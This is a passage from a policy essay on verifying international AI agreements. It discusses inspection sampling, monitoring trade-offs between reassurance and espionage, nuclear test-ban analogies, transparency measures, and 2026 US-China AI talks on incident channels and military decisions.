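Inspectors need only a small number of stretches. The 1,500 rented chips and the weather work left 640 chips unexplained, about 21 per cent of the total. If those chips did secret work all year, 13 random stretches of chip time would have about a 96 per cent chance of including some of it. If the secret work took only 5 per cent of the institute's computing, inspectors would need 59 stretches for a 95 per cent chance. The re-run would also have to expose a false record. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because a cheat could design code and data to pass a partial check.

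Re-running could also help show what the model can do, which satellites cannot reveal. Once inspectors know they have the model the site trained, they can test it on the trusted cluster without letting anyone copy it. If the model only forecasts rain, that would clear the institute. A model that writes software and plans experiments would be general, but it might still be an ordinary commercial assistant.

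Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with employees, because a state could stop people who want to report a violation from contacting inspectors. Regular interviews also help hide who talked, since everyone has a private meeting. They work less well if the state punishes the families of people who talk, or if the few people who know the secret are good liars.

Baker and colleagues say that if a host refuses an inspection, others could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a breach. This is reasonable if the host agreed to the procedure beforehand, but without an agreement, refusal is weak evidence because states also refuse for other reasons. North Korea resisted visits to empty tunnels, and the United States would surely refuse a Chinese request to inspect a classified computing centre.

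In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. One workable scheme would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides had checked. The forecast is encouraging because it rests on pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites. But rival governments would have to pay for the work and allow it in their data centres, which may be the hardest part. For now, a government with a doubtful case could get interviews, document checks and a count of the chips, if the host agreed.

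### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley's main argument is that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. He combines two ideas from arms control research. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that agreements are rare because the access that reassures one state can also expose the other's weaknesses. Nancy Gallagher, in her history of nuclear verification, adds that instruments alone never determine how much checking is enough. Politicians decide how much doubt to accept, and opponents of a treaty can always insist on less doubt.

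Fear of spying and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI makes this worse because it can infer more from the same data. A laboratory's power records might reveal how often it runs experiments, and a rival could store them until better software could extract more.

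Better monitoring can prevent a deal, as a simplified negotiation shows. An inspector needs 60 days of power records to rule out a large undeclared run, and the host is willing to provide up to 90. They can agree on any number in between. New software then lets the inspector manage with 30 days, but it can also extract commercial secrets from anything over 20. The host now offers 20 days at most, so no agreement is possible. If the software had reduced the inspector's needs to 10 days, they could still have agreed on anything from 10 to 20.

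Daley is right that better monitoring can reduce the scope for agreement, but it doesn't have to. Better seismology made a test ban easier to check without exposing much else, because a distant seismograph records tremors and little about the host's factories. His argument applies most strongly to instruments inside a data centre, where secret and ordinary work run on the same chips. A host that refuses those instruments is also only partly protected, since rivals will still use the same software on satellite images and purchase records.

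The dispute over hidden nuclear tests illustrates Gallagher's point. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the tremor. An American experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966 reduced the signal about 70-fold, so there was a real danger that a country could hide a test this way. But a cheat would also need suitable rock, a way to dig the cavity unnoticed and confidence that no radioactive gas would escape. Opponents of a test ban stressed the muffling and supporters stressed the difficulties, and both were making technical claims. Daley expects similar arguments about how small an undeclared training run monitors must be able to find.

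He proposes two ways to slow the cycle. Monitoring systems should separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, and the host should be able to check what they collected and kept. He calls this property "filterability" and says nobody has shown that it would work against a hostile state. Experts should also test claims about cheating against scenarios agreed in advance, with known funding and independent replication, so that opponents cannot raise the standard every time someone meets it.

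Daley's proposals depend on both states wanting early warning. He acknowledges that a state would have little reason to join if it expected a lasting advantage from reaching general AI first. Such a state would also have the most to gain from a covert project.

### Making innocent work easier to recognise

States can make their ordinary projects look less suspicious without waiting for a treaty. To reduce confusion between civilian and military AI, Hickey proposes that states agree on red lines for military competition, share more information, use AI models to make their activities more transparent, and limit particular weapon platforms. He takes the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as his model.

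The first and last proposals would help mainly with limiting weapons, which a hidden general-AI project might not have. Sharing information is more promising for the analyst, provided that the information is hard for a covert project to fake. Audited accounts, real customers and published forecasts from a weather model are much harder to fake than a statement that an institute is peaceful. If 60 per cent of ordinary institutes could provide such evidence and only 10 per cent of covert ones could, providing it would cut the odds that an institute is covert by a factor of six.

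One version of Hickey's third proposal, using AI models for transparency, would take few resources. A model could read thousands of company reports, job advertisements and papers and look for an ordinary explanation for each suspicious site. A forger could also use a model to write false reports, so an analyst should still check a few customers herself.

Making army projects recognisable would help most, since 40 of them reduced the share of correct flags from 59 to 5 per cent in the earlier calculation. An army won't explain its work, but it could declare the number and location of its AI chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a site running 500 chips for a whole year would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than the 10²⁵ that Anthropic has recommended as a threshold. Inspectors could count the chips and rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations without learning what the army does with them.

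If the 40 sites worked together, their 20,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so inspectors would also need to check the connections between the sites. A government could reduce the need for such visits by keeping its civilian AI centres away from military bases, as Harack and colleagues recommend.

If American laboratories published the size of their training runs and Chinese ones did not, secrecy would become a better sign of a covert project in China only if ordinary Chinese companies had similar reasons to publish. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Ordinary companies may therefore not have similar reasons to publish, since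 even a Chinese advertising firm that depends on those chips now has more reason to hide them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to build channels that either could use to question the other privately. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out controls on chip exports.

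Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

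The incident channel still seemed to need work in November. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that before that month's summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and to exchange methods for testing large models.

Presidents Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

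After Shenzhen, the two countries have a dialogue, an agreed incident channel whose working details are unclear, and a broad understanding about military decisions. The announced terms don't require either country to declare training runs or admit inspectors. A suspicious data centre may not even count as an "incident", because that word suggests an accident or an AI system out of control. The governments could fix this easily by agreeing that either may use the channel to ask about a site, and that asking is not an accusation. If they did so before a dispute like the one over Kumchang-ri, the suspicious government could ask its first question privately instead of raising it through a newspaper.

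### Projects too small to declare

Declarations help only with projects above the size at which owners must declare them. As training methods become more efficient, a project above that threshold today might fall below it within a year or two.

States could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that a scheme must cover small data centres. That is prudent, but it means installing and protecting monitoring hardware in many more places, and the scheme would still miss any site that nobody had declared or found. Neither approach would help much if general AI needs only a few dozen chips, as Steven Byrnes forecasts.

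Under the decision rule, the analyst is unlikely to have enough evidence to justify a private question about one of these projects. If two covert projects are hidden among 200,000 organisations, the odds that any one organisation is running one are about 1 to 100,000. A private question needs odds of 1 to 50 in the earlier table, so she would need evidence about 2,000 times as common among covert projects as among ordinary ones. Her three signs together had a ratio of 14,400, but one of them was an unusual number of chips, which a small project would not have. The other two, missing papers and a guarded building, give a ratio of at most 160, and less if one secrecy order explains both.

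An informant with checkable details, or a chip theft traced to one laboratory, might provide enough evidence. Until such evidence points to a small project, a foreign government has no good reason even to ask about it. The host government is better placed because it can question its own laboratories without starting a diplomatic dispute. Each state could promise to look for undeclared projects on its own territory and report what it found. This would help against a reckless company or a criminal group, but not when the government itself is hiding the project.
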